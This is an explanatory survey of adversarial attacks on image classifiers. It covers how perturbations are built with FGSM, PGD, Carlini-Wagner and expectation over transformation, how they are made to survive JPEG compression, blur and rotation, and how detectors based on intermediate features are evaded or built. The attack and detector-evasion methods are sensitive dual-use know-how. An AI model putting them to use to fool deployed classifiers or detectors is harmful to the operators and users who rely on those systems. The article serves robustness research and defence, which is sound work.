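# Measuring whether adversarial images survive transformations and escape detection

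## Background: two tests applied to the same adversarial image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the picture through a series of layers, each computing a new set of numbers from the previous layer's output. The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for every possible label. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier returns the label with the highest probability. The numbers computed between the picture and the label are called the network's intermediate features.

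An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gives a wrong label. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the term to work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues around 2014, although researchers had been editing spam emails to get them past simple filters since 2004. With neural networks, the change needed was surprisingly small, often too small for a person to notice. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes such inputs as evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model without interfering with its training.

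An adversarial image that fools a classifier on the attacker's own computer may fail elsewhere. A website may compress the image, or a phone may resize it. The classifier's operator may also run a detector, which is a rule or trained model that flags inputs as adversarial. The same image therefore faces two tests. The first is whether the classifier still gives the wrong label after a transformation, which is an ordinary image operation such as JPEG compression, resizing, blur or rotation. The second is whether the detector flags the image.

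### The perturbation budget

Without a limit on the changes, an attacker could replace a cat with a dog. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal condition. An altered version x′ of an image x is adversarial if the classifier mislabels x′ and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Some papers also require that the classifier labeled the original correctly. Whether a paper adds this requirement determines which images are in the denominator of every success rate.

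Three distances are commonly used to measure how much an attack changes an image. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, L2 is the Euclidean distance over all pixel values, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. If an attacker changes every pixel of a 100 × 100 greyscale image by 8 levels on the 0–255 scale, the L∞ distance is 8, the L2 distance is 800 and the L0 distance is 10,000. Papers that scale pixels from 0 to 1 would give the L∞ distance as about 0.03, so a limit on the distance is hard to interpret without its norm and pixel scale. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are exact and because a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

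### Three standard attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It starts from the loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's prediction gets worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction, in a single step:

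x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

where y is the correct label. Their explanation for why so crude a step works is that many tiny changes add up. If a network behaves roughly linearly, with n input values and an average weight of size m, the step can shift a unit's output by ε·m·n. With 150,000 input values, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007 (figures invented for illustration), the shift is 10.5, although no pixel has visibly moved. Other researchers have disputed this account, since the unit's ordinary output may grow with n as well. The attack itself is effective either way. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

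Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single large step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any image outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel to the range the budget allows. With a budget of 8 and steps of 3, a pixel that starts at 100 goes to 103, then 106, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on a handful of images from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which is why PGD became a standard test of robustness.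 This remains a conjecture, and their experiments do not exclude rare images with higher loss that PGD misses.

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the most damaging image within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and searched for the smallest change that succeeds. The L2 version of their attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max(max{Zᵢ : i ≠ t} − Zₜ, −κ)

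The first term is the distortion. In the second, Z stands for the logits of x′ and t for the wrong label that the attacker wants, so f falls as the logit for t rises relative to the largest other logit. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attack finds a suitable value by binary search. The parameter κ sets how far the logit for t should exceed the others. At κ = 0 the image only just crosses into the wrong label, while a larger κ produces a more confident mistake but requires more distortion. The attack succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

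Carlini and Wagner's optimiser works with continuous values, but a stored image holds whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the values must be rounded. Rounding changes an image far less than JPEG compression or blur does, but it can still weaken a perturbation this small. Carlini and Wagner repaired the damage by adjusting single pixels after rounding.

### Testing whether the wrong label survives

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed adversarial images, photographed the printouts with a phone and ran the classifier on the photographs. They considered only images that the classifier labels correctly when clean and wrongly when altered, and defined the destruction rate as the fraction of these that return to the correct label after the transformation. The survival rate is the remaining fraction, which the classifier still mislabels.

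At a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, randomly chosen FGSM images had a destruction rate of 12.5%, meaning that 87.5% survived being printed and photographed. An iterative attack that steered each image towards its least likely label was stronger on the digital images, but only 27.8% of its images survived. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks exploit finer patterns, which the camera is more likely to wipe out.

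Their formula doesn't account for whether the clean image still gets the correct label after the transformation. In the same FGSM run, accuracy on clean images fell from 85.3% to 79.8% after they were printed and photographed, so the perturbation may not have caused some of the "surviving" errors.

### Testing whether a detector flags the image

A detector typically gives each image a score and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. The detector in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) is a small network that branches off the classifier at an intermediate layer and outputs the probability that the input is adversarial. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial images that a detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that it flags. The evasion rate is one minus the TPR.

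Suppose five clean images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four adversarial ones score 0.35, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The rates depend on where the operator puts the threshold:

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 25% |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 50% |

The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds, and the AUROC is the area under it. The AUROC equals the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The nine images form 20 pairs of one adversarial and one clean image. The adversarial image scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Some papers reverse the direction of the scores. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023), which concerns text, gives clean inputs the higher scores.

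The AUROC stays at 0.85 on every row of the table while the evasion rate runs from 0 to 50%, so an attacker or an operator cannot use it to predict what will happen at the threshold in use. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend reporting at least the TPR at an FPR of 1%, and preferably the whole curve. Their test of a detector of Metzen's design shows why the FPR matters. The detector caught 99% of FGSM images, but against the Carlini-Wagner attack the best version they could train reached a TPR of 81% at an FPR of 28%. If 100 images in a stream of 10,000 were adversarial, that version would catch 81 and raise 2,772 false alarms.

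Detectability also varies with the attack. *AEGIS* (2026), a detector paper, reports an average AUROC of 91.8% over five categories of attack, with FGSM the easiest to detect at 96.1%. FGSM images also survived being photographed best, which hints at a trade-off between surviving transformations and escaping detection. The evidence for this is weak, because Kurakin and colleagues ran no detector and the two papers used different classifiers and images.

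### What the attacker needs from one image

Each image either has the wrong label or does not, before and after the transformation, and the detector either flags it or lets it pass. That makes eight combinations:

| Wrong label before | Wrong label after | Flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The attack fails |
| No | No | Yes | The attack fails, and the detector flags the image anyway |
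| Yes | No | No | The transformation undoes the attack |
| Yes | No | Yes | The transformation undoes the attack, and the detector flags the image |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The wrong label survives, but the detector catches it |
| Yes | Yes | No | **The attacker succeeds** |
| No | Yes | Yes | The wrong label appears late, and the detector catches it |
| No | Yes | No | **The attacker succeeds**, though the survival rate omits the image |

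An attacker who expects the transformation needs the model to mislabel the transformed image and the detector not to flag it. The joint success rate is the share of eligible images that meet both conditions. The label before the transformation doesn't affect the harm done, although the survival rate counts only images that were already mislabeled.

### Why the order matters

The table does not specify which version of the image the detector receives. A photo-sharing site might screen each upload before compressing it for the classifier. The attacker then needs the original file to pass the detector and the compressed file to fool the classifier. A messaging app might instead compress the picture on the sender's phone, so the detector and the classifier both receive the compressed copy.

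These arrangements can give different results for the same image. Compression might erase the traces a detector relies on but leave the wrong label in place, which would help an attacker in the messaging app but not on the photo site. Compression also changes clean images, so a threshold chosen for an FPR of 1% on original files may produce a different FPR on compressed ones. A study that measures evasion on the original files and survival on the compressed ones applies only to the photo site. Some detectors read intermediate features, which exist only for an image that has gone through the network. To screen the original file with such a detector, the site would have to run the classifier on both the original and the compressed copy.

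A transformation applied to every image before classification is effectively part of the classifier. Carlini and Wagner tested this with a defence that averages every 3 × 3 block of pixels. The blur removed 80% of the low-confidence adversarial examples produced by an attack that ignored it. When they treated the blur as an extra first layer and attacked the combined network, the attack needed no more distortion on average than it did without the blur.

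### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers in their study of detectors. The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has no access to the trained detector. This attacker can train a substitute on other data, make images that defeat it, and rely on those images to transfer to the real detector. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and can optimise against the classifier and detector at once. An attack is fixed if it is made without reference to the detector and adaptive if it is designed against the whole defence.

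Whether a detector passes can depend on which attacker it faces. The detector that reached 81% TPR against the unaware attacker failed completely against the one with full access, who produced images that fooled the classifier and passed the detector while still looking unchanged to a person. Carlini and colleagues therefore see "no justification" for studying the zero-knowledge attacker, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a defence should hold even when the enemy knows how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a slightly lower minimum, that the attacker should know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to send it queries. The fixed attack is still useful as a screen, because a detector that fails against an unaware attacker needs no further testing.

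Adaptive tests make detectors harder to compare. *Attack as Defense* (2021) presents a detector that scores an image by how much effort is needed to attack it again. The paper compares this detector with its rivals assuming the attacker is unaware of them. It then applies adaptive attacks only to its own method, on the grounds that such attacks must be built separately for each defence.

An attacker may have full access to the detector without knowing how an image will be transformed, for example how strongly a website compresses its pictures. Attackers usually handle this by optimising for the average effect over many randomly sampled transformations, a technique called expectation over transformation.

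### Two meanings of robustness

Carlini and Wagner define a neural network's robustness by how easy it is to find adversarial examples close to the original input. Mądry and colleagues train for this property by choosing the network's parameters to minimise the loss on the worst image within the perturbation budget. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks. Robustness in this sense is a property of the classifier that the defender tries to increase.

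Kurakin and colleagues use the same word for the images, writing that FGSM images are more "robust" to the camera. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) defines a robust adversarial image as one that remains adversarial after the transformation. The attacker wants more of this kind of robustness. "Survival" is the safer word because the classifier's robustness and the images' robustness can both be high at once. If an attack fools a classifier on 100 of 1,000 images and 90 of those keep their wrong label after compression, the survival rate is 90%, but only 9% of the images the attacker tried both fooled the classifier and survived.

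## How adversarial images are made to survive transformations

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack compute their gradients on the image before any compression or blur is applied, so they don't favour changes that would survive it. To keep an image misclassified after a transformation, an attacker includes the transformation in the gradient calculation. Each step then improves the attack on the transformed image that the classifier will receive.

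### Why ordinary attacks fail after compression

JPEG compression converts a picture into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and stores the colour at half the resolution in each direction. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrites every block as 64 coefficients, using the discrete cosine transform (DCT). Low-frequency coefficients describe gradual changes across the block, and high-frequency ones describe fine texture. Finally, it divides each coefficient by a number from a fixed table and rounds the result. The divisors are generally larger for high frequencies, which people notice least.

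At a quality setting of 50, JPEG compression with the standard table divides the lowest-frequency brightness coefficient by 16 and the highest-frequency one by 99, then rounds the results. Suppose an attack raises a coefficient from 100 to 124. In the lowest-frequency position, the clean value is stored as 6 and the altered one as 8. These decode to 96 and 128, so the change survives. In the highest-frequency position, both values are stored as 1 and decode to 99, so the change disappears.

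Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, used FGSM to make adversarial images from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories. They attacked OverFeat, an early image network that classified 58% of the clean photographs correctly, and compressed the adversarial images at JPG quality 75.

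| Budget (0–255 scale) | Accuracy before JPEG | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

Compression therefore repaired most of the damage at the smallest budget and little of it at the largest. To test whether any change of the same size would help, they took the pixel changes JPEG had made to each image at the smallest budget, shuffled them, and added them back to the adversarial image. Accuracy fell to 7%. The repair depends on where JPEG makes its changes, and random noise of the same strength does further harm.

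Compression weakens iterative attacks more than it weakens FGSM, and Kurakin and colleagues had found the same pattern with photographed printouts. In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018) attacked 1,000 ImageNet images and compressed the results to a chosen PSNR, a measure of how closely the compressed image matches its source. Before compression, an iterative attack with a budget of 15 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1.6%, while FGSM with a budget of 10 reduced it to 24.4%. After JPEG compression to 25 decibels, accuracy was 45.2% under the iterative attack and 45.7% under FGSM, so the iterative attack was almost no more effective. With lighter compression, to 31 decibels, it was still far more effective (3.1% against 26.0%).

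At maximum compression, JPEG2000, a later format that does not divide the picture into blocks, restored accuracy against the iterative attack to 51.1%, compared with 22.9% for JPEG. But the JPEG2000 files were also smaller, at about 5 kilobytes compared with 9 to 11.5 for JPEG, so the difference may be partly due to heavier compression. At equal PSNR, neither format was consistently the better defence.

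Aydemir and colleagues credited the loss of high frequencies, but tested whole compression formats without isolating that step. *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024) provides more direct evidence by comparing the frequency content of images before and after an iterative attack. The attack adds high-frequency signal, which JPEG is more likely to discard.

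### Expectation over transformation

An attacker can prepare for a transformation by choosing a perturbation that still raises the score afterwards. For example, a hypothetical classifier might take images of two pixels and compute a score of 3 times the first pixel minus half the second. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 1, and raising the score by 2 changes the label. An ordinary attack follows the signs of the weights and makes the change (1, −1), which raises the score by 3.5. If a blur then replaces both pixels with their average, the two changes cancel and the perturbation adds nothing to the score. The change (1, 1) raises the score by only 2.5, but it still adds 2.5 after the blur.

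Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the general method for finding such perturbations, expectation over transformation (EOT). With the usual budget, the attacker solves

maximise over δ: E[ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ], with t drawn from T and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, f is the classifier, and T is a distribution of transformations that the attacker chooses, such as rotations of up to 20° in either direction. E stands for the average over T. The attacker cannot compute this average exactly and estimates it from samples. One iteration goes as follows:

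1. Draw n transformations at random from T.
2. Apply each of them to the current image and run the classifier on the n copies.
3. For each copy, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the untransformed image. The chain rule carries the gradient back through the classifier and then through the transformation.
4. Average the n gradients and use the result for one PGD step.

The attack draws new transformations at the next iteration. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library for attacks and defences, describes the same averaging as a wrapper around an existing classifier.

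In the two-pixel example, suppose the attacker draws one unblurred copy and one blurred copy, and uses the score as the loss. The gradient is (3, −0.5) for the unblurred copy and (1.25, 1.25) for the blurred copy, where each pixel affects the score equally. The average gradient is (2.125, 0.375). Both components are positive, so the attack moves towards (1, 1).

If the blur appears in T less than two times in seven, the average gradient for the second pixel turns negative and EOT returns to (1, −1), which fails whenever the blur occurs. EOT maximises an average, so its image can still fail every time under a transformation that the attacker sampled rarely.

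The original version differs from the formula above in two ways. Athalye and colleagues ran targeted attacks, which seek one particular wrong label, and they replaced the fixed budget with a penalty on visible distortion:

maximise over x′: E[ log P(yₜ | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

P(yₜ | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label yₜ for the transformed image t(x′). LAB is a colour space in which distances roughly match what people perceive. The penalty compares the two images after the transformation. The weight λ sets how much distortion the attacker accepts.

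They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a random target label for each. T combined rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotation of up to 22.5° either way, brightness changes, random noise and shifts in position. It did not include blur or JPEG compression. They then tested each finished image under 1,000 newly drawn transformations. On average, the classifier returned the target label 96.4% of the time.

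The clean photographs kept their correct label only 70.0% of the time under the same transformations, so the transformations alone caused errors. But the transformations almost never produced the target label (0.01%). A targeted test therefore avoids a weakness of the survival rate, which can count errors that the transformation caused. The two measures also have different denominators, because only the survival rate is limited to images that fool the classifier before they are transformed.

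EOT can also treat the rendering of a 3D object as a transformation. A classifier labeled a 3D-printed turtle made this way as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from various angles, and a baseball as espresso in 59 of 100.

### Getting a gradient through JPEG

Rotation and rescaling cause no trouble in the third step above, because a small change in a pixel produces a proportionate change in the output. Rounding does. Moving a scaled coefficient from 2.1 to 2.2 leaves the rounded value at 2, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction. The usual solution is to replace the rounding with a differentiable stand-in. Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, used

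u ↦ round(u) + (u − round(u))³

At u = 2.4 this gives 2.064, with a slope of 0.48. The stand-in differs from true rounding by at most 0.125. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a method for protecting personal photographs from deepfake generators, instead uses a "straight-through" stand-in, which rounds exactly in the forward pass and treats the slope as 1 when computing the gradient.

These two choices affect an attack's gradient differently. Under the cubic formula, the slope is near zero for a coefficient much smaller than its divisor, so the gradient puts little weight on the fine detail that JPEG erases. Under the straight-through rule, the division before rounding and the multiplication after it cancel out in the gradient, so the gradient passes at full strength through every coefficient, including those that JPEG erases. The erasure affects the attack only through the forward pass. *MetaCloak-JPEG*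 reports a non-zero gradient for every pixel, compared with exactly zero under standard JPEG, which removes the original obstacle, although the gradient can still point in a poor direction.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, measured how much an attack weakens when it relies on poor approximations of the transformations' gradients. They attacked a version of BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of transformations to each image, restricted to transformations with exact gradients. With those gradients, the attack cut accuracy from 87.4% to 26.1%. When they instead used the gradients of small neural networks trained to imitate each transformation, accuracy fell only to 65.3%, so an evaluator who used only these networks would have judged the defence far stronger than it was. Treating every transformation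 as if it did nothing worked better, cutting accuracy to 41.3%. The networks could not reproduce a crop, for example, because each output pixel depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away.

### Choosing the compression quality

Even with a good stand-in, the attacker has to decide how strongly to compress. Shin and Song ran targeted iterative attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 7 on the 0–255 scale. They compared attacks built for a single quality setting with an ensemble that combined gradients from three settings and from the uncompressed image. The ensemble gives most weight to the settings at which the attack is currently weakest. The table shows how often the classifier returned the target label, with real JPEG compression at each quality:

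| Attack built for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

The paper's headline 691-fold improvement compares the top and bottom of the last column, and the ratio is so large largely because the baseline is one image in a thousand. The middle row is more informative. Images built for heavy compression failed under light compression and without any, so surviving a strong transformation doesn't imply surviving a weak one. Most of them received the target label only after compression, an effect that *CAA Toward Camouflaged and Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2026) aims for.

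The ensemble works when its settings cover those of the real system, but an attacker often does not know the real settings. The method in the 2024 face-recognition paper therefore smooths the perturbation instead of simulating one quality setting. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) still simulates compression but estimates the quality setting from data, because the accuracy of its JPEG layer depends largely on that setting.

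Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025), in *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, added a search for the quality setting to a Carlini-Wagner attack. For each image the method queries the target system once, then looks for the setting that gives the best attack. They compared three versions:

| Version | Distortion | Quality 70 | Quality 80 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
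| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0665 | 6.1% | 10.9% | 22.1% |
| With a JPEG stand-in at one fixed quality | 0.0684 | 13.1% | 66.4% | 11.5% |
| With the stand-in and the search | 0.1210 | 64.2% | 66.2% | 66.3% |

The fixed version did worse at quality 90 than the attack that ignored JPEG, even though 90 is the mildest compression of the three. The search removed this weakness but produced 82% more distortion than the plain attack. Because the search adapts the attack to the system it queries, the last row does not show that any single image survives at all three settings.

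### Searching for the most harmful disturbance

EOT draws its transformations at random, and random draws may miss the ones that would undo the attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample*, propose looking for those directly. Their attack, IGSA, samples a small random disturbance φ and then changes it to make it as harmful to the attack as possible:

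φ̂ = φ + μ · sign(∇φ C(x + δ + φ))

C is the attacker's loss, which is low when the classifier returns the target label, and μ is the step size. The attack remaps 20 sampled disturbances this way, then updates δ to lower the loss despite them, and repeats this 100 times. The attacker doesn't need to list the expected transformations, because the disturbances are patterns of pixel changes.

They ran targeted attacks on ImageNet with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. The combined transformation in the last column enlarges the image by 15%, rotates it by 5° and distorts its perspective. Each cell gives the range of success rates over three classifiers (VGG19, ResNet34 and a vision transformer):

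| Attack | Blur | JPEG, quality 50 | Rotation by 10° | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3–9.3% | 2.1–31.3% | 4.2–43.8% | 0% |
| PGD with EOT | 87.5–91.7% | 89.2–100% | 40.3–79.2% | 22.9–27.1% |
| IGSA | 87.5–97.2% | 91.9–100% | 75.0–96.7% | 27.0–50.8% |

Most attacks in the comparison succeeded on nearly every image before any transformation, so the transformations caused almost all of PGD's failures here. IGSA's advantage over EOT is small for blur and JPEG and much larger for rotation. For VGG19, all but one of the published success rates are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of about 48 images. If so, the gap between EOT and IGSA under JPEG on that network (93.8% against 95.8%) is a single image.

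The paper also argues that EOT would need about 350 million times as many samples as IGSA to come equally close to the most harmful disturbance. That figure assumes a convex loss around the image and treats EOT as adding random noise, although an attacker who expects rotations can sample rotations. The measured advantage is smaller. Under strong noise, IGSA exceeded 80% success with 5 samples per step, while the EOT attacks reached about 60% with 50.

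### Attacks on random-transformation defences

Defenders can transform images deliberately, and can choose the transformations at random so that the attacker doesn't know what will happen to a given image. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2018) attributed the strength of two such defences to their randomness and lack of usable gradients. Attackers can use EOT to address the randomness and differentiable stand-ins to address the lack of gradients. For several years, EOT was the standard way to test random defences.

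Sitawarin and colleagues then showed that the standard test could be badly misleading. They built the strongest random defence they could, drawing on 33 kinds of transformation and tuning their strengths automatically. The defence applies random series of transformations to several copies of the image, and averages the classifier's probabilities over the copies. They attacked it with EOT and with a new attack of their own:

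| Attack | Accuracy on Imagenette | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The paper's abstract gives that column's result as a reduction of 83% compared with 19%, but these are percentage points, and the table gives 18 for EOT. On the small CIFAR-10 photographs the two attacks differed by only 4 points, so the weakness of ordinary EOT depends heavily on the data.

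The new attack has the same access to the defence and the same budget as EOT, but it optimises better. Ordinary EOT computes a separate loss for each transformed copy and averages the losses. The new attack first averages the logits over the copies, then raises the largest wrong logit relative to the correct one. It also reduces the influence of some paths through the network when it computes the gradient, and it uses momentum, which carries part of the earlier steps into the next one. Momentum alone reduced accuracy to 23%, while the other two changes together reduced it to 51%.

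The paper attributes this to noise in the sampled gradients. Different random transformations can give gradients that point in very different directions, and even an average of ten may be a poor guide. In the simplified case the paper analyses, the error from this noise shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. In the paper's measurements, stronger attacks did have less variable gradients.

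An attack can therefore fail under random transformations either because no surviving image exists within the budget or because the attack did not find one. The Imagenette attack failed for the second reason, although most researchers would have concluded the first.

### What survival costs

In the two-pixel example, the ordinary attack needs a budget of about 0.57 per pixel to raise the score by 2. An attack that must also survive the blur needs 0.8, or 40% more. Athalye and colleagues also observed in real images that a wider range of transformations requires a larger perturbation. Surviving rotation alone takes less distortion than surviving rotation, shifting and rescaling together.

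An attack designed to survive JPEG can still distort the image more under a fixed L∞ limit, because two attacks can stay within the same limit while changing the image by different amounts overall. In Shin and Song's comparison, the ensemble attack had an average L2 distortion of 4.41, compared with 3.89 for the attack that ignored JPEG, under the same L∞ limit. When the limit is very small, the ensemble attack is also less effective on uncompressed images. With a limit of one level per pixel, the untargeted ensemble attack reduced accuracy to 27.9% at JPEG quality 25, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary attack. Without compression, it reduced accuracy to 9.1%, compared with 1.6% for the ordinary attack.

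Most of the computation comes from sampling, since every step requires a pass through the classifier for each sampled transformation. Zhang and colleagues report that PGD with EOT took about 18 times as long as plain PGD, and IGSA about 17 times as long. Attacks on random defences also need more steps. The attack by Sitawarin and colleagues needed over 1,000 iterations before its results levelled off, while they consider 10 steps of PGD nearly sufficient for an ordinary classifier. A comparison that gives every attack the same small number of steps therefore tends to understate how many images can survive.

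### Survival under unfamiliar transformations

Optimising an image for one transformation can make it more fragile under another. The perturbation (1, 1) survives the blur because it changes both pixels equally. For the same reason, subtracting the average brightness from every image reduces it to (0, 0). The perturbation (1, −1) has an average of zero, so the subtraction leaves it unchanged and it still raises the score by 3.5.

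EOT therefore comes with "no guarantees" outside the chosen distribution, as Athalye and colleagues put it. They measured their 96.4% on fresh samples from the same distribution they had used to make the images. Such a test can show whether the attacker drew too few samples, but not whether the images survive a transformation that the distribution leaves out. Their printed objects are better evidence of that, because the real camera and lighting only approximately matched the simulation. Both objects still received the target label in most photographs, which suggests that an attack made with a sufficiently broad distribution can also work in conditions close to it, though two objects are too few to show how close they must be.

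Attacks do less well under larger departures from the conditions they were designed for. IGSA does not use a list of transformations, yet it succeeded in only 27% to 51% of cases when resizing, rotation and a change of perspective were combined. Soares de Souza and colleagues leave JPEG2000, which does not use the block-based DCT that the JPEG stand-ins imitate, to future work.

*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner et al., 2025) found that two learned compression methods, which use neural networks, removed adversarial noise better than JPEG did, especially for vision transformers. Knowing the compressor helps an attacker only in some cases. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested attacks designed for particular learned compressors. The attacks broke compressors that produce less realistic reconstructions, but those with highly realistic output remained hard to attack.

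## How detectors use a classifier's intermediate features

A small change to an image can alter its label only if the change grows somewhere between the pixels and the logits. An operator can record the intermediate features at every layer, so a detector may find signs of an attack that a person could not see in the image.

### From an image to a decision

Most feature-based detectors handle a new image in the same way:

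1. Run the classifier on the image and record the numbers that one or more layers produce, called activations.
2. Reduce these numbers to a single score, which should be higher for adversarial images.
3. Flag the image if its score is above a threshold chosen in advance on clean images, and otherwise return the classifier's label.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give an exact rule for setting the threshold. The operator scores n clean images that were not used to build the detector and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target FPR of α, the threshold is the score whose position in the list is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. With 999 images and a target of 5%, that is the 950th score. On average, this keeps the FPR at or below the target if later clean images resemble the ones the operator scored.

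Transformations can break that condition. When Yun and colleagues changed the clean images severely, the old thresholds could flag too many of them. Resetting the thresholds on clean images from the changed conditions brought the false positive rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36% in five tests. Yun and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating after any change to preprocessing, which would include compression.

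The threshold requires only clean images. Whether the detector also needs adversarial ones depends on how it computes the score.

### A network trained on attacks

Metzen and colleagues used a small detector network to compute the score. They first trained a 32-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, which labeled 91.3% of clean test images correctly. They then attacked every training image and trained the detector to distinguish clean images from altered ones using the classifier's activations at one layer. They kept the classifier's parameters fixed while training the detector.

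The test images were an equal mix of clean and altered ones, so guessing would score 50%. The detector's accuracy exceeded 80% against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and 90% against every attack that cut it below 10%. This was surprising in 2017 because it meant that changes too small for people to notice were regular enough for a network to recognise.

These accuracies are hard to convert into an evasion rate. A detector with 90% accuracy might flag 10% of clean images, which is far too many for most websites. The altered half of the test set also included images that had failed to fool the classifier, which an attacker would have no use for.

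For most attacks, the detector worked best when attached to a middle layer, where the features are fairly abstract but still have the full spatial resolution of the image. DeepFool, an attack that moves an image step by step across the nearest boundary between two labels, was easier to detect from a later layer.

The group repeated the experiment with a different classifier on ten classes from ImageNet. Detection accuracy was at least 85% for every attack except an iterative one with a small L2 budget, where the detector did no better than guessing. A detector trained on the same attack with three times the budget then recognised the small-budget images with 78% accuracy. Those images therefore carried a detectable trace that the first detector had missed, even though it was trained on them, so one detector's failure is weak evidence that an attack is undetectable.

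### Distance from clean features

An alternative is to measure how far an image's features lie from those of clean images. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, define the usual scores. Let z be the image's feature vector, and let r₁ to rₖ be its distances to the k nearest vectors in a batch of clean images, in increasing order:

- Mahalanobis distance: √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))
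- Nearest-neighbour distance: (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k
- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID): −1 / [(1/k) · Σⱼ log(rⱼ / rₖ)]

In the first formula, μ is the mean of the clean features and Σ is their covariance matrix, which measures how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to changes in directions where clean images vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1 among clean images. A shift of 5 from the mean gives a distance of 0.5 if it is in the first feature and 5 if it is in the second.

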